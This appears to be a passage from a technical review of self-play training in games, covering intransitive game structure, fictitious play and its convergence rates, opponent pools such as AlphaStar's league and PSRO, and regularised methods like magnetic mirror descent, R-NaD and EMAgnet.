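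Other results from human play suggest that strong cycles are uncommon. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) describes large amounts of intransitivity as rare in competition data. In a model fitted to match-ups between characters in the fighting game Super Street Fighter IV, even in the most cyclic trio, one character beats the next only 59% of the time. Bertrand and colleagues' consistent ranking of strong Lichess players fits the spinning top's narrow upper end but is not evidence about its middle.

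### What a sample can hide

The shape found in computer play also depends on which agents are sampled. Czarnecki and colleagues chose agents to cover the full range of strength, but note that this does not guarantee an even sample of strategies at each strength. They added agents that try to lose, which affects the bottom of the shape, and they warn that the AlphaStar sample is skewed. Their choice of equilibrium may also make the top look wider than it is, because the most evenly spread equilibrium can include many equally good strategies that draw with one another, as in the top cluster of the open version of rock-paper-scissors.

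An unrepresentative sample can also make a game look more transitive than it is. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, show that similar competitors tend to form a clear ranking even in a game with many cycles. When payoffs change smoothly with the players' traits, the payoff between two similar strategies is the difference between their ratings plus a much smaller remainder.

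The disc game makes this concrete. Suppose all the sampled policies lie near the point (0.5, 0), and write them as (0.5 + a, b) and (0.5 + c, d). The payoff of one policy against the other is

0.5(d − b) + (ad − bc)

The first term is a difference of ratings, where a policy's rating is −0.5 times its second coordinate. If no offset exceeds 0.05, this term can reach 0.05, but the cyclic remainder can't exceed 0.005. A researcher who sampled only these policies would find a nearly perfect ranking, even though the game is entirely cyclic. More generally, Cebra and Strang show that halving the spread of the population cuts the squared size of the transitive part to about a quarter and that of the cyclic part to about a sixteenth.

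An exception occurs where the gradient of self-play is zero, as at the centre of the disc. Around such a point, no rating difference dominates the payoffs, so cycles can survive among almost identical policies. A population that has settled near such an equilibrium may therefore keep its cycles, while one that is still improving looks transitive.

This is a concern for the narrow top of the spinning top. The strongest agents in the experiments came from the same two search methods, run with greater depth or more simulations, and may play very similarly. Their clear ranking is good evidence about agents of that type but much weaker evidence about strong play in general, especially on a full-sized Go board, for which the sample of small-board agents contains no relevant strategies.

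*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) had a mixed reception at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The published meta-review called it "a borderline paper" and reported that one reviewer still thought it was not ready. It praised the new perspective but asked the researchers to show that their findings were useful in one application of their choice. In their published reply, Czarnecki and colleagues suggested that designers could build richer training environments by deliberately adding cyclic interactions to games that also reward skill. They also explained that their estimate of how much information players can exchange in video games assumes 15 control inputs per second. At one bit per input, ten minutes of play would carry 9,000 bits. They said that similar bounds are harder to work out for board games.

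They also explain in their reply that population size in the theorems means the number of strategies, not the number of networks. A single network can represent a huge number of behaviours if it takes an extra input that selects among them, as some AlphaStar agents did. A developer may therefore be able to cover a wide layer without storing a separate network for each strategy.

Go provides the most direct challenge to clean layers. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) argues from the spinning-top hypothesis that games between very capable programs such as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Yet the policy trained for the paper beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. In a layered game, all members of a cycle must belong to the same layer, so one layer would have to stretch from ordinary amateurs to a program stronger than any human.

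Nash clusters allow such upsets, as when strategy D beats A. But the clusters depend on which players are in the sample. A sample of only KataGo and an amateur has two clusters, with KataGo on top, and adding the adversary puts all three in a single cluster.

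## Fictitious play and pools of past opponents

A learner that responds only to its newest opponent can cycle through the same strategies, so an obvious remedy is to respond to all earlier opponents at once. George W. Brown of the RAND Corporation proposed this in 1949 as a way to solve zero-sum games iteratively. He published it in 1951 under the name fictitious play, and most methods that train against a pool of past opponents descend from it.

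### Brown's algorithm

In fictitious play, each player keeps a record of everything the opponent has played. In every round, each player picks the pure strategy that would have earned the most against that whole record, which is a best response to the opponent's average strategy so far.

In modern textbook versions of fictitious play, the two players choose simultaneously. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's players took turns, so the second player responded to a history that included the first player's latest choice. The simultaneous version is closer to self-play because, in a symmetric game, two players who break ties in the same way always make the same choice, so one sequence describes them both.

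*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when the players break ties in favour of rock first and paper second. Each total in the table is what that move would have earned over all earlier rounds.

| Round | Rock total | Paper total | Scissors total | Choice | Average after the round (rock / paper / scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
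| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rock | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper | 50% / 50% / 0% |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper | 33% / 67% / 0% |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Paper | 25% / 75% / 0% |
| 5 | −3 | 1 | 2 | Scissors | 20% / 60% / 20% |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Scissors | 17% / 50% / 33% |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | 2 | Scissors | 14% / 43% / 43% |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | 2 | Scissors | 12% / 38% / 50% |
| 9 | 1 | −3 | 2 | Scissors | 11% / 33% / 56% |
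| 10 | 2 | −4 | 2 | Rock | 20% / 30% / 50% |

After ten rounds the average is still lopsided. Rock would have earned 2 points in ten rounds against it, so its exploitability is 0.2. The rest of the sequence follows a simple pattern, in which the learner plays rock for seven rounds in all, then paper for nine, then scissors for eleven, and so on. Wang's formulas give the averages at the end of some of the scissors runs:

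| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 0.22 |
| 900 | 31.1% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.6% | 0.0022 |

The learner still cycles from rock to paper to scissors, and its latest choice is always a pure strategy with exploitability 1. Its average strategy settles because each run makes up a smaller share of the record than the one before. Run n lasts 2n − 1 rounds, and the record holds n² rounds when it ends.

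The same pattern explains how fast exploitability falls. A move draws with itself, so its total doesn't change while the learner plays it. The highest total can rise only when another move overtakes it, and then by at most one point. After t rounds there have been about √t runs, so the highest total is at most about √t. Exploitability is that total divided by t, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

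### How fast the averages converge

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs that the players' average strategies guarantee under fictitious play approach the game's value. This holds whatever the players choose first and however they break ties. Her proof also covers the version in which they take turns, which seemed faster in her numerical examples.

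The proof works by induction. It assumes the theorem holds for every smaller game made by deleting some of the strategies, and it divides play into long blocks of equal length. It then bounds the gap between the two players' best totals, meaning what the best fixed choice on each side would have gained by now. If some strategy is never a best response during a block, the players behave exactly as they would in a game without it, so the gap grows only slowly. If every strategy is a best response at some moment in the block, no total can lag far behind the best one. The gap at the end of such a block is at most four times the block's length times the largest payoff in the game, however long the players have been playing. In both cases, the gap divided by the number of rounds goes to zero.

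In a symmetric game, this gap per round is twice the exploitability of the average. Robinson gave no rate, but Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, note that her induction implies one. If the players have m and n strategies, the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For rock-paper-scissors that is t^(−1/4), so under this bound a tenfold improvement could take 10,000 times as many rounds, though it actually takes 100 times as many. For two players with ten strategies each, the bound rises to 10^18 times as many.

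In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in every game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this in 2014 with a game in which each player names a number from 1 to n and the first player scores 1 if the numbers match. If ties between best responses are always broken in the least helpful way, the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n). Their construction runs a slow sequence for the two-number game inside the three-number game, that one inside the four-number game, and so on. The slow rate depends on how ties are broken. In their simulations with random tie-breaking, fictitious play converged at about Karlin's rate in the same games, and later researchers proved that rate for these games under any fixed order of preference among tied strategies.

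Wang removed the dependence on ties with a ten-strategy game in which no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the strategies form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and play stays in one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next. The payoffs between copies undo the progress made in each, so learning partly starts over at every visit, and the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (November 2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the polynomial rate can be arbitrarily slow. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they build a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. With k = 8, each player has 76 strategies, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and a computer-checked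 proof in the language Lean confirms it. They leave open which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

These games are designed to make fictitious play converge slowly, and the results don't predict its speed in ordinary games. But they rule out a general guarantee that fictitious play gets close to equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps. Convergence is slow partly because players choose in discrete rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites Christopher Harris's 1998 proof that the continuous-time version converges much faster, at a rate of 1/t.

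### Games that are not zero-sum

Robinson's theorem does not extend to games in which the players' interests partly overlap. Shapley (1964), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gave an example in which each player names 1, 2 or 3. The first player scores 1 if the numbers match, and the second scores 1 if its number is one lower than the first player's, with 3 counting as one lower than 1. All other payoffs are zero, and in the only equilibrium both players choose each number a third of the time.

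Starting from (1, 1), the second player eventually switches to 3. The first player then moves to 3 as well, the second moves to 2, and play returns to (1, 1) after a cycle of six combinations. Shapley calculated that the runs of each combination grow exponentially, with each run eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The newest run then always makes up about 32% of everything played so far, so the averages circle the equilibrium forever. In rock-paper-scissors, the newest run's share falls towards zero.

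Fictitious play also converges in some other classes of game, including potential games, in which a single function tracks how every player gains from changing strategy. But Robinson's theorem does not cover games with three competing sides, or games in which partners are also rivals.

### From payoff tables to neural networks

Even in two-player zero-sum games, Brown's algorithm needs a payoff table with a row for every strategy, and for poker or StarCraft that table is too large to write down. A learner in these games has to approximate both the best response and the average of past best responses.

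Averaging is harder than it looks in a game with several moves. Suppose a poker player uses policy A in half of all hands and policy B in the other half. A always bets its weak cards, and if the opponent raises, A always calls. B bets its weak cards one time in ten, and always folds to a raise. Averaging the two policies move by move would mean calling a raise half of the time. But a player who has bet weak cards is ten times as likely to be using A as B, so the true mixture calls in 10 cases out of 11. At each decision, each policy's choice must count in proportion to how often that policy's own earlier moves would have led there:

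σ(s, a) ∝ λ₁ × x₁(s) × π₁(s, a) + λ₂ × x₂(s) × π₂(s, a)

Here σ(s, a) is the probability that the averaged policy takes action a in situation s. π₁ and π₂ are the two policies being averaged, λ₁ and λ₂ are their shares in the average, and x₁(s) and x₂(s) are the probabilities that their own choices allow s to arise.

*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) introduced fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious play that learns from sampled games. It uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response and supervised learning to produce the average policy. If the learner draws whole games from its past policies in the right proportions and trains a network to imitate the moves in them, it doesn't need to compute the weights in the formula, because situations that a policy rarely reaches also rarely appear in its games.

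Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, gave each agent two neural networks. One learns an approximate best response to the other players' average behaviour throughout training. The other learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses, and so represents its average policy. An agent plays from its average network in 90% of games and from its best-response network in the other 10%. The best-response games are necessary because they provide the only training examples for the average network.

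The two networks learn from separate memories. The best-response network learns from a window of recent games, in which the other players mostly use their average networks. The average network learns from a reservoir, a random sample in which every action the agent has taken as a best responder is equally likely to appear. Once the reservoir holds its limit of M examples, the agent stores the nth example with probability M/n, replacing a random old one. Early best responses therefore count as much as recent ones, as Brown's algorithm requires.

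Heinrich and Silver tested the method on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Exploitability fell to 0.06, which the exact version of the algorithm reaches after about 1,000 passes through the whole game. Learning diverged when they replaced the reservoir with a window of recent examples, and standard reinforcement learning also diverged. In Limit Texas Hold'em, which people actually play, the method came close to the best programs of the time, which relied on expert knowledge.

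### Choosing which past opponents to face

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, so a learner with a hundred stored versions spends a hundredth of its games on each, including the ones it always beats. DeepMind's researchers addressed this in AlphaStar with prioritised fictitious self-play. If w(B) is the learner's current win rate against stored opponent B, it meets B with probability

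p(B) = f(w(B)) / sum over all stored C of f(w(C))

They used two choices for f. The first, f(w) = (1 − w)^k, favours the opponents that beat the learner most often, and a larger k makes the preference stronger. The second, f(w) = w(1 − w), favours opponents at the learner's own level. For a pool of four, with k = 2, the rules give these shares of the training games:

| Learner's win rate | Equal shares | Hardest first | Closest match first |
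|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 80% | 25% | 4% | 29% |
| 50% | 25% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 25% | 73% | 16% |

Favouring the hardest opponents shifts the learner's goal from its average result over the pool towards its worst result. Under equal shares, a learner loses little on average by ignoring one rare opponent that beats it every time, whereas the hardest-first rule soon gives that opponent most of the training. But a learner that almost never wins gets little signal about how to improve, a problem the closest-match rule avoids.

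The rule also fixes a weakness in the scheme that OpenAI used for Dota 2, in which a stored version's score could only fall. When win rates track current results, an old opponent is chosen often again soon after the learner forgets how to beat it. But the hardest-first rule gives no games to an opponent that the learner has a recorded 100% win rate against, so the record stays at 100% even if the learner forgets how to beat that opponent. To detect this, the developer has to set aside some games to check.

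A single win rate per opponent can also hide which maps or tracks make that opponent hard to beat. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method for games with many such levels. For each past opponent, it stores the levels on which the learner's result fell furthest short of what it could probably have achieved. In a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest level separately could miss the hardest combination.

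### Responding to the equilibrium of the pool

Another drawback of equal weights is that the average depends on how many near-copies the pool contains. Suppose it holds nine versions that always play rock and one that always plays paper. The best response to the average is paper, which the pool already contains. Training an agent to beat paper would be more useful, since paper already beats every rock player in the pool.

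The double oracle algorithm, which H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, handles this by weighting the pool differently:

1. Start with a pool of one or a few strategies.
2. Fill in the table of payoffs between all members of the pool.
3. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which players may use only these strategies.
4. Find a best response to that equilibrium mixture among all the strategies in the full game.
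5. If the response wins on average, add it to the pool and return to step 2. If not, stop.

In a symmetric game, every member of the pool scores at most zero against the pool's equilibrium, so any response that scores above zero must be new to the pool. A finite game has finitely many pure strategies, so the algorithm must eventually stop. When it does, no strategy in the full game beats the pool's equilibrium, which is therefore also an equilibrium of the full game.

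In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with rock gains paper and then scissors. The equilibrium is then an even mixture of the three, and the algorithm stops there with exploitability exactly 0, whereas fictitious play only approaches 0. In the disc game, the algorithm needs at most three best responses. A learner that starts at a point on the rim adds the point a quarter turn clockwise and then the point opposite the start. Mixing the two opposite points equally gives the centre.

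Stopping double oracle early can give a much worse result. If the pool contains only rock and paper, its equilibrium is to always play paper, which has exploitability 1. The averages in fictitious play tend to improve over the rounds, whereas double oracle may keep a highly exploitable mixture until the missing strategy is added.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, carried double oracle over to large games under the name policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Deep reinforcement learning supplies the approximate best responses, and simulated games supply the payoff table. A component called the meta-solver turns the table into weights for the pool, and the choice of weights determines the method:

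| Weights on the pool | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Everything on the newest policy | Iterated best response, the exact form of naive self-play |
| Equal weight on every past policy | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

The proof that double oracle stops at an equilibrium assumes exact best responses, which a neural network cannot guarantee. In some games, the pool also has to grow very large.

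### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, which DeepMind described in the journal *Nature* in 2019, is the best-known large system built on these ideas. StarCraft II players choose one of three races with different units, see only part of the map, and can pick among many plans that beat some rivals and lose to others. AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate recorded human games. Then 12 agents kept learning inside a league that also held frozen copies of their earlier versions, with different jobs:

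- The three main agents, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind meant to release. They played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% against the whole league with prioritised sampling. The last 15% were against old versions that they could no longer beat and against past exploiters.
- Three main exploiters trained to beat the main agents. When one won more than 70% of its games against them, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy and reset it to the network that imitated humans.
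- Six league exploiters trained against the whole league and looked for strategies that no member could handle. The league stored copies of them too, and sometimes reset them.

An exploiter can be useful even if it has only a risky early attack that beats the main agents and nobody else, because the main agents then have to learn a defence. Resetting the exploiters stops them from turning into ordinary strong players, and returning them to human play gives each new search a varied starting point.

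DeepMind compared the training schemes in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. They rated each agent against a set of test agents and also recorded its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions:

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | about 70% |
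| Past versions, prioritised | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |

The agent trained by naive self-play lost most of its games to at least one of its own past versions. Training against past versions fixed this, but after the same number of steps, the agent trained on all of them equally was rated 376 points lower, so the self-play agent would be expected to score about 90% against it. Prioritised sampling recovered part of the lost rating. The even mix of self-play and prioritised sampling kept the old skills and was about as strong as naive self-play, since a 21-point difference in rating gives the stronger agent an expected score of only 53%.

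Adding both kinds of exploiter to the blended scheme raised the rating from 1540 to 1824. This gain is much larger than any sampling rule gave over naive self-play, which suggests that the kinds of opponent in the pool matter more than how they are sampled. The comparison covers a single matchup and one training length, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other games. Past versions of the agent are also the easiest opponents to prepare for, since the agents trained on pools had met them. The full system reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

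### A growing history in Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of history length from the rest of the training scheme, using the programming game Core War. In this game, two or more short programs, called warriors, run in the same simulated memory. Each tries to make the others crash, for example by scattering invalid instructions where an opponent will execute them, and the last one running wins. Code and data share the memory, so warriors can also copy or rewrite themselves.

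A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors. In each round, an evolutionary search looked for a warrior that did well in a battle with the champions of the previous K rounds. To maintain variety, the search stored the best program found for each combination of two traits: the number of processes a warrior launches and the amount of memory it touches. With K = 1, a new warrior faced only the last champion, and with K = 10 it faced all the previous champions.

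Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of training against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together the resulting programs beat or tied 96% of these warriors, but each program alone beat or tied only 28% on average. Most had learned to beat little besides the opponent they trained against.

They then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors and counted three-way cycles among the champions. Raising K from 1 to 10 cut the number of cycles by 77%. Part of this reduction follows from the training goal. A champion that beats all its predecessors cannot belong to a cycle with two of them, so a perfect search with full history would leave no cycles. The count therefore measures how well the search met its goal, and is weak evidence about whether the champions form cycles with warriors from outside the run.

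To test that, Kumar and colleagues matched the champions one on one with 317 human warriors that the search had not trained against. The share that a champion beat or tied, which they call its generality, rose over the rounds at every history length, including K = 1. The best warrior they describe from the full-history runs beat 80% of the human programs outright. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, though not in code.

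A growing history clearly reduced cycling, but facing a succession of new opponents was enough to make the champions more general. Even with K = 1, each round's search began from the code of all earlier champions, so old skills could survive in the programs without old opponents to test them. This may explain why short histories did as well as they did. A neural network that overwrites its parameters does not keep its earlier versions in this way.

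### What a pool costs

Fictitious play needed 900 rounds to bring its exploitability in rock-paper-scissors down to about 0.02, and finding a best response in that game only requires comparing three totals. In a large game, finding each best response takes a training run. AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, and ended with almost 900 stored players.

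Developers save time by cutting each training run short or by continuing from the previous policy. In theory, fictitious play tolerates approximate best responses only if the errors shrink towards zero over the rounds, which a fixed training budget per round does not ensure. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, warn that short runs fill the pool with undertrained policies, that starting each run from scratch becomes impractical in games with many possible actions, and that larger pools bring diminishing returns. Their system applies fictitious play to racing and pursuit games with continuous controls, and they report that it converges up to three times faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. They credit a policy network that can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same situation, because a network that can represent only one tends to fit itself to the latest opponents.

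A second drawback of training against a pool is that games against weak opponents teach the learner little. When the learner wins 95% of the time, the variance of the results is about a fifth of that in an even match. The AlphaStar agent trained equally against all past versions shows how wasteful this can be. Equal weighting also slows the response to anything new, since the hundredth policy to join the pool receives 1% of the games. Prioritised sampling reduces the waste, and PSRO avoids games against members with no weight in the equilibrium, but both need up-to-date results against the pool. A full payoff table for 900 players has 404,550 pairings. A smaller pool may be enough, as in the fixed-memory theorem for layered games, if the developer knows how wide the layers are.

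The third drawback appears at the end of training. The guarantees apply to a mixture of policies, and playing that mixture exactly means keeping hundreds of networks. Heinrich and Silver's second network replaces them with a single imitation, but it makes copying errors, which are likely to be worst in situations that came up too rarely to leave many examples in the reservoir. DeepMind released AlphaStar's main agents rather than a mixture, so the evidence for their strength is their results against people and test agents, and no convergence theorem covers the networks that people played.

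Methods built on fictitious play and double oracle do not reliably produce the least exploitable agents, which makes their extra resource demands harder to justify. Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in games of moderate size and found that simpler methods without a pool could match or beat them.

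## Regularised self-play without an opponent pool

Developers can also try to stop the circling with regularisation, which does not require storing old opponents. The agent still plays its current self, but the learning rule adds a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a chosen reference policy. The payoffs push the policy around the equilibrium, while the penalty pulls it towards the reference. If the pull is strong enough, the policy spirals inward instead of orbiting.

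### The magnetic mirror descent update

Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced a simple rule of this kind, magnetic mirror descent, in 2023. Rudolph and colleagues, a group that includes Sokota, give its update as follows. The new policy is the π that maximises

Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

The sum runs over the available actions a, and q(a) is what each action earns on average against the current opponent, which in self-play is a copy of the learner. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

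KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a))

The divergence between two policies is 0 when they are identical. Relative to an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, the 40/30/30 mixture has a divergence of 0.01, and always playing rock has a divergence of 1.10.

The first term of the update rewards a high payoff and on its own would make the learner jump to a best response. The last term penalises moving away from the old policy π_old, so a small step size η keeps each change small. Together, these two terms are the multiplicative weights rule, which drifts away from the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors. The new middle term penalises distance from the reference policy ρ, called the magnet, and α sets the strength of the pull.

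The maximum has a simple formula:

π_new(a) ∝ [π_old(a) × e^(η q(a)) × ρ(a)^(ηα)]^(1/(1 + ηα))

With α = 0 this is multiplicative weights again. If the reference is the even mixture, ρ(a) is the same for every action and cancels, so the pull acts only through the exponent 1/(1 + ηα). An exponent slightly below 1 brings unequal probabilities closer together.

### From an orbit to an inward spiral

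In rock-paper-scissors, with the even mixture as the reference and η = α = 0.1, suppose a policy plays 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. The payoffs alone would raise paper to 30.3%, lower scissors to 29.7% and leave rock at 40.0%. The pull towards the reference lowers rock to 39.9%. This change is tiny, but the pull acts towards the even mixture at every step, while the sideways pushes from the payoffs cancel out over a full cycle.

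Near the even mixture, each step multiplies the learner's distance from it by

√(1 + η²/3) / (1 + ηα)

The top of the fraction is the outward drift of multiplicative weights, and the bottom is the effect of the pull. A full turn takes about 109 steps at η = 0.1, whatever the value of α:

| Strength of the pull α | Distance after one full turn, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 times |
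| 0.01 | 1.08 times |
| 0.05 | 0.70 times |
| 0.1 | 0.41 times |
| 0.2 | 0.14 times |

The orbit shrinks once α exceeds about a sixth of the step size. With α = 0.1, the learner's exploitability falls from 0.1 to about 0.001 in five turns. This is the exploitability of the latest policy, so the learner doesn't need to store or average earlier ones.

### What a fixed reference costs

Rock-paper-scissors flatters this method because the reference happens to be the equilibrium. Suppose instead that rock earns 2 for beating scissors, while the other wins still earn 1. The equilibrium is now 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors, but an even-mixture reference keeps pulling the learner away from it. The learner comes to rest where payoff and pull balance, with each probability proportional to ρ(a)e^(q(a)/α). This resting point is a regularised equilibrium, and it depends on α:

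| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2% | 38.9% | 23.9% | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 49.7% | 23.5% | 0.034 |
| 0.01 | 25.2% | 50.0% | 24.8% | 0.0035 |

With a weaker pull, training settles at a better point but takes longer to get there. Because α must stay above a certain fraction of the step size η, cutting α tenfold may require cutting η tenfold too, which makes convergence about a hundred times slower. The usual compromise, called annealing, is to start with a strong pull and weaken it during training.

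Savcı tested magnetic mirror descent without that step. After 5,000 steps with a fixed pull, it had solved ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but its exploitability was stuck at 0.12 in a random game with ten strategies per player. Unregularised gradient learning scored 2.5 in the same game. Savcı adds up both players' possible gains, so these figures are double the usual exploitability.

### Snapshots: R-NaD and DeepNash

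Moving the reference can also remove the bias, without weakening the pull. In the modified game with α = 0.1, the first regularised equilibrium has an exploitability of 0.034. If the learner makes that policy its new reference and trains until it settles again, exploitability falls to 0.005, and a third round reduces it to 0.001. Each new reference is closer to the true equilibrium, so the pull towards it biases the learner less.

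This is the idea behind regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, which DeepMind used to train its Stratego program DeepNash. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds the pull into the payoffs. With α for its strength, player 1's payoff becomes

payoff − α ln(π₁(a₁)/ρ₁(a₁)) + α ln(π₂(a₂)/ρ₂(a₂))

where a₁ and a₂ are the two players' actions. A player who chooses an action with probability 60% when the reference gives it 30% pays a fee of α ln 2, or 0.07 if α = 0.1. The opponent receives the fee, so the game stays zero-sum. The two copies play this altered game until their policy stops changing, that policy becomes the reference, and the process repeats.

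Stratego is a hard test because each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see until they clash. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* puts the number of possible states at 10^535. DeepNash chooses each move directly from its network, without looking ahead. According to *Stratego Master*, it won 97.1% of 800 games against other programs and 84% of its games against expert human players. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that it reached the top three on the online platform Gravon.

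### Running averages: GARIP and EMAgnet

A snapshot is out of date as soon as the learner changes. Two methods from 2026 instead pull the learner towards a running average of its own past. When a learner circles an equilibrium, that average lies near the equilibrium, so the pull moves the learner closer to it.

Savcı's method, GARIP, first takes an optimistic step, which anticipates the opponent's next move, and then moves the policy a fixed fraction β of the way towards the average of all its past policies. This pull vanishes when the policy equals its average, so it does not displace the equilibrium. Savcı proves that GARIP converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium that uses every strategy, but only conjectures that it converges from elsewhere when β is small. In larger games with a large β, the policy sometimes reached its average too early and stopped moving while still exploitable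 by about 0.1, so a training run that has stopped cycling has not necessarily found an equilibrium.

Any moving reference can also lag too far behind the learner and pull it back to an old policy. Savcı tested this with neural networks in the Coin Game, a standard two-player benchmark, by freezing each agent and training a new opponent to beat it. Ten of 40 agents lost to the new opponent when the reference was a snapshot replaced every 200 updates, and none did when it was a running average that gave the newest policy a weight of 1%.

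Both references were about 100 updates old on average. But the snapshot's age rises to 200 before each replacement, while the running average's age stays constant. Savcı found that the maximum age best predicted failure, and replacing the snapshot every 100 updates also prevented the collapses. Across all settings tested, the failure rates were 25% for the running average and 32% for snapshots, which were too close to tell apart. The running average's main advantage is therefore that its usual settings are safer.

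Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, average the network's parameters rather than its policies. After each update, the reference parameters move a small fraction τ of the way towards the current ones:

θ_ref ← (1 − τ) θ_ref + τ θ

Their objection to an even-mixture reference is that it pulls equally towards every action, including hopeless ones. To test this, they added a "forfeit" action worse than any normal result to a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. They then made the game harder still by requiring the player to walk four steps across a small grid to reach the square for rock, paper or scissors, with a forfeit for missing all three. They did the same with Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and gave each method 700 trial settings in every game. Exploitability over 24 runs averaged:

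| Game | Even mixture, pull reduced linearly | Even mixture, pull reduced by power law | EMAgnet, latest network | EMAgnet, averaged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| The same with a forfeit action | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| The same with a grid to cross | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel with a grid to cross | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

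The methods do equally well in plain rock-paper-scissors, and EMAgnet pulls ahead as bad actions are added. Maidment and colleagues explain that the even-mixture reference first pushes the learner towards forfeiting, and by the time the pull is weak enough for the learner to stop forfeiting, it is too weak to make the learner mix its moves. EMAgnet's reference gradually drops forfeits once the learner does. Even so, no method got below 0.17 in any version of a game with three sensible moves. EMAgnet's pull damped the cycle, but its policy kept circling close to the equilibrium.

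The averaged network was often less exploitable than the latest one. Averaging the parameters of very different networks can produce a useless network, but a slow-moving average mostly combines recent, similar versions. Averaging also helped in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) found the averaged network consistently stronger than the latest one. After seven days of plain self-play training on four graphics processors, their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

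### Seven algorithms in five games

Magnetic mirror descent resembles the policy-gradient methods used for single-player problems. The most common one, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), follows the gradient of the expected reward, limits the size of each update and adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, which acts much like a pull towards the even mixture. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO would do well in games with hidden information if tuned properly.

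This went against a long-held assumption, described in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, that algorithms grounded in game theory would clearly beat general-purpose policy gradients in such games. Rudolph and colleagues suggest why earlier comparisons might have missed this. Researchers expected PPO to fail and may have tuned it carelessly. They often judged it by head-to-head matches, which can mislead in non-transitive games, and the best settings involve far more randomness than is usual in single-player problems.

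They compared seven algorithms:

- Three generic policy-gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, PPO and a variant called PPG.
- R-NaD.
- Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play, known as NFSP.
- PSRO, the neural version of double oracle.
- ESCHER, which builds on counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard way of solving poker that reduces regret separately at every decision.

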